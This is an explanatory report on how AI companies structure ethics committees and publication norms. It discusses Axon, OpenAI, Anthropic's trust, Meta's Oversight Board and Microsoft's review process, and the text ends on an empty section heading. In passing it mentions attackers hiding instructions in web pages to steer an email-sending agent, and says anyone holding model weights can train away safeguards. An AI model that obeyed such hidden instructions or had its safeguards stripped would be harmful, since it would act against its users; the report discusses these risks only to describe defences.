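# Ethics advisory committees and publication norms in AI research

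## What ethics committees and publication norms are

Companies and research institutes that develop artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves which uses of it to sell and which findings to publish. When a choice is ethically difficult, many consult an ethics committee, a standing group that reviews or advises on the ethics of an organisation's work. They also draw on publication norms, which are shared expectations about what research to make public, when, in what detail and to whom.

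In 2022, the ethics committee at Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons, voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial of drones carrying Tasers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). But within weeks the company announced a much broader plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. Nine committee members resigned and Axon halted the plan, as Fronteras Desk reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

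While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and that they had reported them to the US government, but they did not publish their methods (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

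### Where a committee sits in a company

The OECD's principles on corporate governance define it as a set of relationships between a company's managers, board, shareholders and other stakeholders, such as workers, customers and the communities it affects. Shareholders own the company and elect its board of directors. The directors set long-term strategy and hire and fire the senior executives, who run the business from day to day. Many ethics committees, including Axon's, have "board" in their names, but that does not make their members directors or give them any of these powers.

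Under the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies incorporate, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. But if most of them have no conflicting interest, and they decide carefully and in good faith, courts will not second-guess a business decision even if it turns out to be unwise, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. So directors can normally reject an ethics committee's advice after hearing it. They still have a legal reason to ask for advice, because the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided that the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the question falls within the expert's competence.

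An ethics committee can sit in different places in this arrangement, and its position largely determines its power. A company can form one from its own employees, who advise the executives, or appoint outsiders, as Axon did. Either way, the committee is usually advisory, and the organisation may decline to follow its conclusions. The members who left Axon wrote that they had always understood their role to be "advisory only". When OpenAI announced a council of outside specialists in mental health and related fields in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Advice can still influence decisions. OpenAI postponed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT that the council had unanimously opposed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

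A committee of directors can have much more power. In Delaware, a board may delegate most of its authority to a committee, but only if every member of the committee is a director. OpenAI has a committee of this type, though it belongs to the board of the nonprofit above the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that this nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation says its Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (interview republished in Fortune, 2025). Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done this, so outsiders cannot judge how it uses this power.

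People who are not directors can also have legal power over a company, but only if a contract or the company's founding documents grant it. A committee with this power is binding, meaning that the organisation has a legal duty to follow its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, gets its power by contract. Anthropic used company law. A Delaware company may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and Anthropic gave such a right to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of its board. The trust does not rule on individual products, so its influence on any one of them is indirect.

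### How it differs from a review board and a safety team

Universities have long had a more specialised kind of ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board. These boards protect the rights and welfare of people who take part in research, usually by reviewing studies before they begin. If a university laboratory asks volunteers for photographs of their faces to train a recognition system, the board will ask whether the volunteers consented and how the laboratory will store the pictures. An AI ethics committee would consider the strangers whom a police force might one day identify with the finished system, who are outside the review board's focus. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, compares the prepublication reviews at some AI organisations to the work of institutional review boards, but notes that the two differ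 in purpose and timing.

The staff of a technical safety team find out what a system can do and how it fails. Anthropic has a group called the Frontier Red Team; a "red team" attacks a system to find its weak points. In July 2026 the group published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Establishing that such an attack works takes technical skill, but a mathematician has no special authority to decide who should learn of it and how soon.

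*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI systems internally, proposes an organisational design based on this difference. A team of employees with technical and governance expertise would assess a system and write a report, and a separate, more independent board would read the report and make the final decision. The paper also cautions that an outside board's strength is limited by its authority and depends heavily on who can overrule or disband it, which applies to ethics committees in general.

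The two functions are not always clearly separate. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee deals with subjects that a safety team also handles, but it governs and does not run the tests. In this report, an ethics committee is any body whose task is to judge what the organisation ought to do, whatever its name.

### What an AI organisation can publish

AI researchers usually publish openly. They post papers on free online archives, often before peer review, and many post their code as well. Partnership on AI counts the move away from closed journals among the field's major successes. It argues that openness lets other researchers catch errors and repeat experiments, allows people outside the original laboratory to work on defences, and makes the benefits less likely to stay in private hands. Its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), uses "publication" to include blog posts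 and open-source code as well as journal and conference papers.

AI developers have become less open with their most powerful systems. Solaiman (2023) found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on principles of openness tended to release theirs.

A piece of AI research has several parts, and its owner can share each to a different degree, although arguments about openness often assume that an organisation must publish everything or nothing. The table draws mainly on the options that Partnership on AI sets out.

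| Part | What it is | A way to share less of it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | The insight behind the work, such as a new way to train a model | Explain the principle and leave out key details |
| The results | What the researchers measured or proved | Report the finding without the method |
| The code | The programs that prepare data and train, test or run the model | Release code that works on one processor but does not scale to hundreds |
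| The data | The examples used for training and testing | Release a small set, enough for others to check the results |
| The model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Release a smaller or altered version |
| Use of the model | Access through a website or a programming interface, without the weights | Limit how often each user can send requests |

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, makes finer divisions. It lists more than a dozen components, with separate entries for training code, evaluation data and the documents that describe the model. For questions of misuse, the most important distinction in the table is between releasing the weights and offering only use of the model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. A company that offers only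 use of the model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

Partnership on AI warns that merely announcing that a new capability exists could be dangerous in some cases, because others would learn that it can be achieved.

Solaiman arranges the options for releasing a whole system on a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release (OpenAI's approach to its language model GPT-2 in 2019), use on the developer's own site, use through a programming interface, downloading, and fully open. A system's position on this scale does not fully determine who can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use it. For example, anyone may be allowed to download a very large model, but people without the computers to run it still can't use it.

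Researchers can also set a publication date in advance, wait until defences are ready, or share the work only with people they trust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a norm that combines several of these options. Researchers who cannot safely publish their materials would either show them to vetted outsiders who can repeat the work, or announce at once that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen. The paper compares this to how drug companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they observe but keep their manufacturing processes secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026 when they disclosed that the weaknesses existed but withheld the methods, although they did not commit to a date for releasing the rest.

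### Dual use

Publishing AI research raises ethical questions mainly because so much of it is dual use, meaning that people can use the same knowledge or technology for good or harm. The term originally referred to goods with both civilian and military uses, but many people now use it more broadly. Partnership on AI gives the example of video manipulation techniques, which a film studio can use to swap one actor's face for another's and an abuser can use to make fake pornography of a real person. A method for breaking a cipher is even more directly dual use, because defenders learn from it what they must replace and attackers learn how to read protected data.

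The label "dual use" is too broad to determine how research should be handled. It fits most general-purpose software, and a rule against publishing anything dual use would stop nearly all AI research. It also covers findings that call for opposite treatment. In July 2026, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES, noting that they did not affect any system in use. Later that year, it withheld weaknesses it had found in cryptography that people rely on every day.

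### Why the two decisions belong together

In decisions about both products and publication, people inside an organisation weigh a harm that has not happened yet, and the organisation stands to gain or lose from what they decide. It can lose from caution as well as from haste. Partnership on AI, for example, describes a developer that delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor that uses the delay to launch a similar system without them.

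Ethics committees and publication norms are mostly voluntary, though outside authorities do get involved. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose. OpenAI's agreements with state authorities cover Kolter's committee at the company, but by Kolter's account they largely confirm powers it already had.

When a company lets anyone download a model's weights, it launches a product and publishes research at the same time, so the same committee may decide on both. OpenAI's safety committee comes close to this role when it asks for a model's release to be delayed. Partnership on AI describes pre-publication reviews that range from a checklist for the individual researcher to approval in several stages, and its 2021 white paper urges research leaders to consider consequences earlier in a project.

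Mistakes in publication are harder to undo than mistakes with products. Axon could halt its drones before any reached a school, and a company can often withdraw a product that has gone wrong, but nobody can recall a method that others have read or model weights that they have copied.

An organisation that wants to handle these decisions well starts with the committee's powers, position and members. It then needs a way to bring the right cases to the committee, and it needs to know what will happen when executives reject the advice. Later, the organisation or an outsider will want to know whether the committee has changed anything. Universities and conferences run their own reviews, which cover research that no company committee sees. Once an organisation has a result, it has to judge whether the result is too dangerous to publish, whether to release a model in stages, and how to warn the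 people at risk from a flaw without teaching others to exploit it. Whenever it chooses secrecy, others will have to work out whether the reason was safety or commercial advantage.

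## Designing an ethics committee: powers, position and members

Anyone who sets up an ethics committee has to decide what it will do, what legal form it will take, who will sit on it, how it will reach decisions and what resources it will have. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discussed these choices for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They judged each option by whether it would help a committee reduce the risk of serious harm, especially to large groups of people. They noted that few others had studied the question, so their conclusions rest mostly on reasoning and a handful of real committees.

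### Responsibilities

A committee can advise the company's directors on strategy. Directors often work part-time and depend on what managers tell them, so an independent second opinion has some value. The committee might argue for more safety research, question a military contract, or warn that new investors who care mainly about profit could gradually change what the company does. It can raise these points before the company has spent much money on a plan. But directors can normally reject the committee's advice, so this role only works if they want that advice.

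The committee can also oversee individual model releases and publications, while the company still has a chance to prevent harm. An internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The committee can write general rules, such as allowing outsiders to use powerful models through a controlled service but not to download their weights. It can instead examine each case, which takes far more time and technical knowledge.

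Some of the committee's possible jobs overlap with work that other staff may already do. The committee can help assess a system's risks, perhaps by looking for hazards that the safety team has missed or by paying outsiders to attack the system. This adds a layer of defence, but the safety team may become less thorough if it expects the committee to catch its mistakes. The committee can also check whether the company's general procedures for managing risk work in practice. This would add little where internal auditors already do it, but in a young AI company without auditors, the committee could find problems that nobody else is looking for, if its members have the right expertise and enough time.

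Many AI companies have ethical principles, but these are usually too vague to settle specific cases. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Google's principles included "be socially beneficial", and an ethics committee could have decided whether releasing an easily misused model would violate that. Such decisions matter more if the company has to follow them and the public can read the principles. Otherwise, the process may be ethics washing, the use of ethical language or bodies to look responsible without changing what the company does.

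Finally, employees can bring concerns to the committee. Suppose an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, and the head of the project threatens to fire anyone who delays the launch. A committee that is independent of management could take the matter to the directors and advise the engineer on legal protection. This only works if employees know about the committee and trust it, and at least one member has experience with such cases. Schuett and colleagues consider this role very promising but warn that a committee could easily make things worse.

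A committee can take on several of these jobs, but they require different people and different amounts of work. Ten outsiders who meet twice a year can give useful advice on strategy but can't review every launch or deal with an engineer's urgent complaint. It therefore makes sense to decide what the committee will do before choosing its members.

### Legal structure

The table compares internal advisory committees (made up of employees), external advisory committees (made up of outsiders) and binding committees. A separate legal entity sometimes supports an external committee.

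| | Internal advisory | External advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Good, because members know the staff and the company | Depends mostly on what the company chooses to share | Depends on the rights in the contract or charter |
| Independence | Weak, because members work for the company | Stronger, though the company may choose and pay the members | Potentially strong, if members choose their successors and the company cannot cut their funding |
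| Protection from dismissal | Little, because executives can disband the committee | Little, though closing it may attract bad publicity | The contract or charter can restrict removal |
| Legal force | None | None | A claim for breach of contract, or shareholder rights that a court can enforce |

Employees know whom to ask and can often see what a project team is doing. But they will find it hard to oppose a product their managers want to sell, and they have little protection if they do. In 2022, Twitter effectively closed its ethical AI team by firing several of its members.

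Outside members can object more freely because their careers don't depend on the company. However, they may take a long time to learn how the company really works, and an advisory committee has no legal power to make up for that. The committee can still put pressure on the company by publishing its advice or resigning. Employees may then threaten to leave, which could worry a company that struggles to hire enough good engineers.

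Schuett and colleagues think that binding committees are likely to be more effective, and that creating one is a more credible commitment to safety. They also expect most companies to resist creating one because it would reduce the company's power. Meta and Anthropic have both accepted such limits on their power, using different legal tools.

### How a contract binds Meta

Two legal entities separate Meta from the Oversight Board, whose members rule on posts by Meta's users. The first is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim instead of benefiting named people. Meta appoints the trustees and funds the trust several years at a time. The trust funds the second entity, a limited liability company (LLC), which the trustees manage. The trustees also formally appoint the board's members, who sign contracts with the LLC.

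Meta has agreed by contract to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, so if the board decides that Facebook wrongly removed a post, Meta has to restore it. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta may decline them.

This arrangement protects the members fairly well. Meta doesn't pay them directly, so it cannot simply stop the salary of a member whose ruling it dislikes. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. A committee of members proposes new colleagues and recommends whether to renew or remove existing ones.

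The contract has limited legal force, though. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company that ignored such a committee would, at worst, be legally liable for breach of contract. The committee could not make the company carry out the decision. In Meta's case, the LLC would presumably have to bring the claim, and Meta appoints the trustees who manage the LLC. The embarrassment of openly breaking its promise probably does more to hold Meta to the contract than the threat of a lawsuit.

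### How a share gives a trust most of Anthropic's board seats

In April 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no AI ethics committee other than the Oversight Board that could make binding decisions. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed a structure based on company law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This allows directors to put safety ahead of some profit. But in an ordinary public benefit corporation, shareholders who disliked that choice could elect different directors.

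Anthropic changed its charter to create Class T shares, which carry no claim on profits and which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that these shares let the trust elect and remove some of the directors, and that the number of those directors grew as the company reached time and funding milestones. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

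The trustees influence products mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give the company's leaders on major decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the company's prospectus, that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they think a model is too dangerous to release, they can tell the executives. If the executives refuse to listen, the trustees can ask the directors to intervene and can replace the directors they elected. This is slower than a veto, but it has a firmer legal basis than Meta's contract, because a court can enforce a shareholder's right to elect directors.

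Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the trust kept its four board seats. The listing added a second special share, Class F, which belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Holders of ordinary voting shares split the other 49.9%. So if the founders agree, they win any general vote, but they can't fill a majority of the board.

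The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days, whereas the trust's special share has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Formally, this is the strongest position of any ethics committee in this section, but it has several weak points in practice. One is that the trust has the right to choose a majority of the board but holds that majority only if it fills its seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who held each seat shortly before the listing. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei,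 entitled to break a tie.

Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what could override the trust. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust's rules as undisclosed. After reading the prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could overrule the trust if they acted together. If this is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against the people who run the company. The founders may have intended this, but readers who want a check on the founders should give the trust less credit.

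Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members lend some support to this view. They are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All have experience that bears on what AI may do to society, but none became known for AI research. Much depends on whether they choose directors who understand the technology, and on the quality of the information they receive. The charter in force before the listing at least required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

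### Members and pay

A company normally has to pick the first members itself. Its directors can appoint them, as Axon's did, or it can create a temporary group to search for candidates, as Meta did. Schuett and colleagues generally favour a temporary group because the first appointments can decide whether the committee survives, so someone with time and expertise should make them. They think a committee is more independent if it chooses its own new members after that. Otherwise, the company could slowly change the committee's direction by replacing people as their terms ended.

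Zinner reports that trustees of Anthropic's trust serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and that a majority of them appoints new trustees after notifying a committee of the company's board. If the trustees choose badly, nobody outside the trust can easily correct it. Short terms may also make trustees reluctant to disagree with colleagues who will soon vote on their renewal.

The rules for removing members matter as much as the rules for appointing them, because nobody should lose a seat over how they voted. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a larger majority than usual and a specific reason, such as breaking the committee's code of conduct.

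Independence also depends on what members can expect to gain later. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but in August 2026 the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to avoid annoying its executives, and requiring a gap of a year or two between the roles would reduce that temptation.

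Ethics committees vary widely in size. In 2023, the Oversight Board had 22 members and Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee, had 20. Google's 2019 council had eight, and Anthropic's trust has five seats. A large committee can take more cases and include a wider range of people, while a small one can discuss a problem more easily and agree sooner. However, a single conflict of interest affects a larger share of the votes in a small committee. Schuett and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the number of members should grow with the number of cases.

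They expect most committees to need technical, legal and ethical expertise, and they recommend including people from groups that have often suffered discrimination, partly because a varied committee is more likely to notice unfamiliar risks. Directors may take an advisory committee more seriously if it has well-known members. But famous people have little spare time, and a company may want them mainly for publicity.

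Pay should reflect how much work the company expects. Axon paid $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, so a member who went to both of the year's official meetings would have earned $15,000, plus travel costs. Oversight Board members, who work part-time, reportedly receive salaries of at least $100,000. Unpaid service avoids any suspicion that the company has bought its advisers, but few qualified people will give up a day a week for nothing, and relying on volunteers can exclude people who can't afford to work for free. For anything beyond occasional advice, paying members through an independent fund seems better than not paying them.

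### Quorums and votes

Most committees decide by voting, so their rules need to specify a quorum (the smallest number of members who must take part for a vote to count) and the majority required. They also need to specify the group from which the majority is calculated (for example, all members or only those who vote), which is easy to overlook.

A rule requiring "a two-thirds majority" can mean two-thirds of the members present or two-thirds of the whole committee. In a committee of nine with a quorum of six, if only six members attend, a proposal needs four votes under the first reading but all six under the second. The table shows the number of votes needed under each reading.

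| Members present | Votes needed if the rule counts those present | Votes needed if it counts all nine members |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |

A majority can mean a majority of the members present or a majority of all members. In a committee of nine, both readings require five votes when eight or nine people attend. They differ when several members are missing, as will often happen at a meeting called in a hurry. If the rule counts only members present, four people can decide for the whole committee. If it counts all members, each absence has the same effect as a vote against, and one abstention can block the proposal.

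A third reading counts only the votes cast. If six members attend and two abstain, three of the remaining four votes are enough, so a third of the committee can make the decision. Axon's 8–4 vote against its Taser drone trial would have exactly met a two-thirds rule of this kind.

A strict voting rule can make a committee more or less cautious, depending on what happens when a vote fails. Suppose a committee of nine needs six votes to pass a decision, however many members attend. Six members meet to discuss a risky product, and five of them want to stop it. If the company needs the committee's approval to launch, the product has only one supporter and cannot go ahead. If the company may launch unless the committee objects, the five opponents are one vote short and the launch proceeds. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold or quorum can bias a committee towards inaction. When a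 committee has to object to stop a launch, inaction allows the launch to go ahead.

The Oversight Board decides by a majority of the members present. Members may not vote on behalf of absent colleagues or abstain when deliberating on a case. These rules suit a body that has to give each user an answer. A committee that advises on strategy has less need to force a vote, and it may help the directors more by reporting exactly how and why its members disagreed.

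Timing can also determine whether a committee has any influence. The Oversight Board's rules require at least eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person and, except in emergencies, two days' notice for a remote one. Eight weeks would often be too long for a company about to release a model. If only the company can call a meeting, the committee may not meet until after the company has made its decision. So members should be able to call meetings themselves at short notice, and the rules should list events that trigger a meeting automatically, such as a planned release.

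If the committee's decisions are binding, the contract should also say whether the company can ever override them. Schuett and colleagues suggest one possible compromise, in which the directors could overrule the committee only with as large a majority as the committee had reached. A unanimous decision would then be very hard to overrule, and a narrow one less so.

### Money, information and outside help

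An ethics committee may need anywhere from almost no money to tens of millions of dollars. Besides pay and travel, the money may go to staff who prepare meetings, do research and draft reports. Axon's committee got this help from the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University's law school. Without such support, members who have other jobs will spend much of their time on administration.

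A company that funds its ethics committee month by month can pressure the committee without making a threat. Meta pays for its Oversight Board several years in advance, which makes this harder, though the board will eventually need more money. Donations from charities would make a committee more independent of the company, but it is not obvious why a charity should pay for a rich company's ethics advice.

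Information is probably harder to secure than money. Managers can leave out bad news, delay a document until it is too late to matter, or hide the important page in a very long report. Even without meaning to mislead, they may describe their own project too favourably. Complaints from employees may be too negative. Internal auditors and outside inspectors are likely to be more neutral, but a committee does best to compare several sources. An external committee should therefore ask for a written right to request documents and speak to staff before its members agree to serve, because the company has more reason to grant it while still trying to recruit them.

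The committee may also want to hire a law firm, an auditor or a university group that can test a model. Outside help is worth the cost when the members lack the necessary skills or have reason to doubt what the company tells them. But if the company has already commissioned a competent outside test, repeating it may use up the budget without revealing much.

### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. The council had eight unpaid outside members and no power to stop a project. It was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

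Two of the appointments caused immediate protest. Kay Coles James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, objecting to her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment revived an internal dispute about Project Maven, Google's AI work for the US Department of Defense.

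Within days, Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he was leaving the council. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing its creation and before it had held a meeting.

The obvious explanation is that Google chose the wrong people. Schuett and colleagues write that the two appointments contributed to the council's failure, and the timing supports this, since the protests began as soon as Google published the names. A careful search would probably have warned the company about the reaction, whether or not the protesters were right. Some people thought that a council advising on technology used by the whole public should include a prominent conservative, but Google had no independent group to defend its choices and no agreed procedure for handling a challenge to a member. Closing the council let Google avoid choosing between keeping James,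 which would have angered its employees, and removing her, which would have seemed to punish her for her politics.

Other critics thought the council would have failed with any members, because it had too little power. Eight unpaid outsiders meeting four times a year could not have learned much about a company as large as Google, and Google could have ignored their recommendations. Acquisti's resignation partly fits this view, since Schuett and colleagues interpret it as a protest against how Google had set up the council. Members had little reason to endure public criticism for a role with so little influence. Google also lost very little by closing the council, since it had no contract to break, no fund already set aside and no shareholder rights to take back.

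The appointments explain the council's quick collapse much better than its lack of power does, however. Many weak advisory committees last for years because nobody cares enough to attack them. With eight uncontroversial members, the council would probably have survived its first year but changed little, and outsiders might have taken longer to notice this. A company that wants to avoid both a quick collapse and a committee without influence should let an independent group choose the members. Before it announces any names, it should also agree in writing what the members may see and what the company must do with their advice.

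## Getting the right cases reviewed: Microsoft's system

An ethics committee can only judge the cases that reach it, even if it has good members, enough money and a right to see documents. Someone, usually an engineer or a salesperson, has to notice that a project raises an ethical problem and report it. That person knows the project well but may have a deadline to meet and little training in ethics. A company can make reporting compulsory, but it then has to define what people must report. If the definition is too narrow, dangerous projects will go ahead without review, and if it is too broad, reviewers will spend their time on harmless projects and may rush the rest.

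Microsoft has been working on this problem since 2016. Most of what outsiders know about its system comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in publishing its successes. But in 2025 reporters uncovered a serious case that the company's controls had missed, so outsiders can compare Microsoft's description of the system with at least one of its failures.

### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

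Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether, an internal advisory committee, in 2016. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Its members came from the engineering, sales and research departments, with one from the Office of the Chief Economist, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted the committee to write policies in advance and respond to specific problems, according to a statement that Horvitz later showed in a lecture.

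Aether divided much of its work among smaller groups. By 2020, these groups covered sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, explanations of AI decisions, reliability and safety, how people interact with AI, and engineering practice, according to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*.

In 2017, the working group on sensitive uses proposed three criteria for deciding which projects needed special review. *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, gives them in full. A project was sensitive if its use or misuse had a significant probability of:

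- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- damaging someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as their access to credit, housing, education or a job
- restricting human rights, such as privacy or freedom of assembly.

These criteria describe effects on people and don't mention any technology. This is probably why they have lasted while the typical case has changed from face recognition to chatbots and then to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. Microsoft's current wording is slightly broader, covering any foreseeable use or misuse that "could" have one of these effects, so employees no longer have to judge whether the harm is likely before they report a project.

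At first, Aether handled the cases itself. The working group discussed each one, took the hardest to the full committee, and sometimes sent senior executives a summary with several options. In 2019, Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent department headed by Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel. The office took over the sensitive-use reviews. With help from Aether's experts, it also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the detailed rules that Microsoft's teams must follow when they build AI systems.

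The move made sense because people with other full-time jobs can draft criteria and argue about a difficult case once a month, but they can't answer sales teams every day. A permanent office can, and it can also keep a record of earlier decisions so that similar cases get similar answers.

Aether now advises executives, the Office of Responsible AI and engineering teams on new problems. It organises "Laser studies", in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months examining a technology that might be disruptive. Two of these studies covered GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and OpenAI's GPT-4, months before either became generally available.

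Aether's place in the wider system has become less clear. In its report on 2024, Microsoft still listed the committee among the teams that work on responsible AI. The governance chapter of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) does not mention Aether. It describes a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, which holds quarterly oversight meetings under Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with a committee of the company's directors. Descriptions of Aether as the body that approves Microsoft's AI products are therefore several years out of date.

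### A police request for face recognition

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a unit in an online training course, describes how the system handled one request. A law enforcement agency wanted a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the building.

Microsoft trains its staff to recognise sensitive uses, and an employee who finds one reports it through a central online tool. In this case, an employee submitted all three uses. The tool sends each report to a local "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who knows the company's AI rules and acts as a link to the central office. The Champ worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer to establish the facts and assess the risks. Reviewers also check whether earlier decisions on similar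 cases already provide an answer. Here they decided that all three uses needed more discussion and sent them to Aether's working group on sensitive uses.

The working group decided on each use separately. It rejected use in traffic stops because face recognition makes more mistakes in uncontrolled conditions, particularly with women and minorities, and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed Microsoft to build a trial version for the prisons on the condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff and exchanged feedback with Microsoft, and the customer came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. If the group could only have accepted or rejected the whole contract, it would have had to either approve a use it thought dangerous or block two it thought manageable.

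The working group could also have referred the case to the full Aether committee, which advised Microsoft's senior executives, who made the final decision on new kinds of cases with high stakes.

By 2023, the process had changed, and a Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI ran the reviews and set the requirements, according to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023). For the hardest cases, the team sought advice from a Sensitive Uses Panel of Microsoft engineers, researchers, lawyers, human rights specialists and others. Under both arrangements, product teams must do what the reviewers require, but senior executives remain in charge. Microsoft has no legal duty to anyone outside the company to follow its reviewers' conclusions.

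*Governing AI* also describes a California police department that wanted to run face recognition in real time on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Microsoft turned down the deal because it considered this use premature. This may be the same request as the one in the training course, although there the customer gave up the traffic-stop use after Microsoft explained its concerns. In either version, Microsoft lost some business because of the review, which is better evidence that the review matters than a safeguard the product team might have added anyway. Horvitz's history reports that reviews also led Microsoft to refuse or limit other customers' projects, but doesn't identify them.

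### Approval with conditions

In most of the examples that Microsoft has published, the product went ahead with extra safeguards. The table gives four of them.

| Product | Main concern | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Neural Voice, which copies a person's voice | Impersonating someone without their agreement | Customers must apply and state their purpose, and the speaker must consent |
| Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report | A summary that doesn't match the radiologist's findings | A radiologist must review and approve the draft before it enters a patient's record |
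| Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot | Mimicking a real person | A filter blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars | Harmful actions, including ones that an attacker has hidden in a web page | The user must approve any action that sends or changes something, unless the original instructions already allowed it |

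Such conditions can make a difference. By the end of Smart Impression's public trial, radiologists were accepting half of its drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. They substantially changed or rejected the rest, and without the approval step, some of those drafts might have gone straight into patients' records.

The safeguard for Copilot Cowork has a weakness. A user who gives broad permission at the start may not see each action before the agent takes it, and people in a hurry are likely to give broad permission.

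Microsoft has also turned some of its individual decisions into general rules. The reviews led to its Limited Access policy, under which customers must apply to use certain services, including Custom Neural Voice and face recognition, and Microsoft approves only purposes on a fixed list. The policy bars customers from using the voice service to impersonate politicians in ways that could mislead the public. The Office of Responsible AI also sets restrictions in advance for some other uses of AI, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). With these rules, reviewers don't have to consider the same question for every new customer.

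### Nine sensitive cases a week

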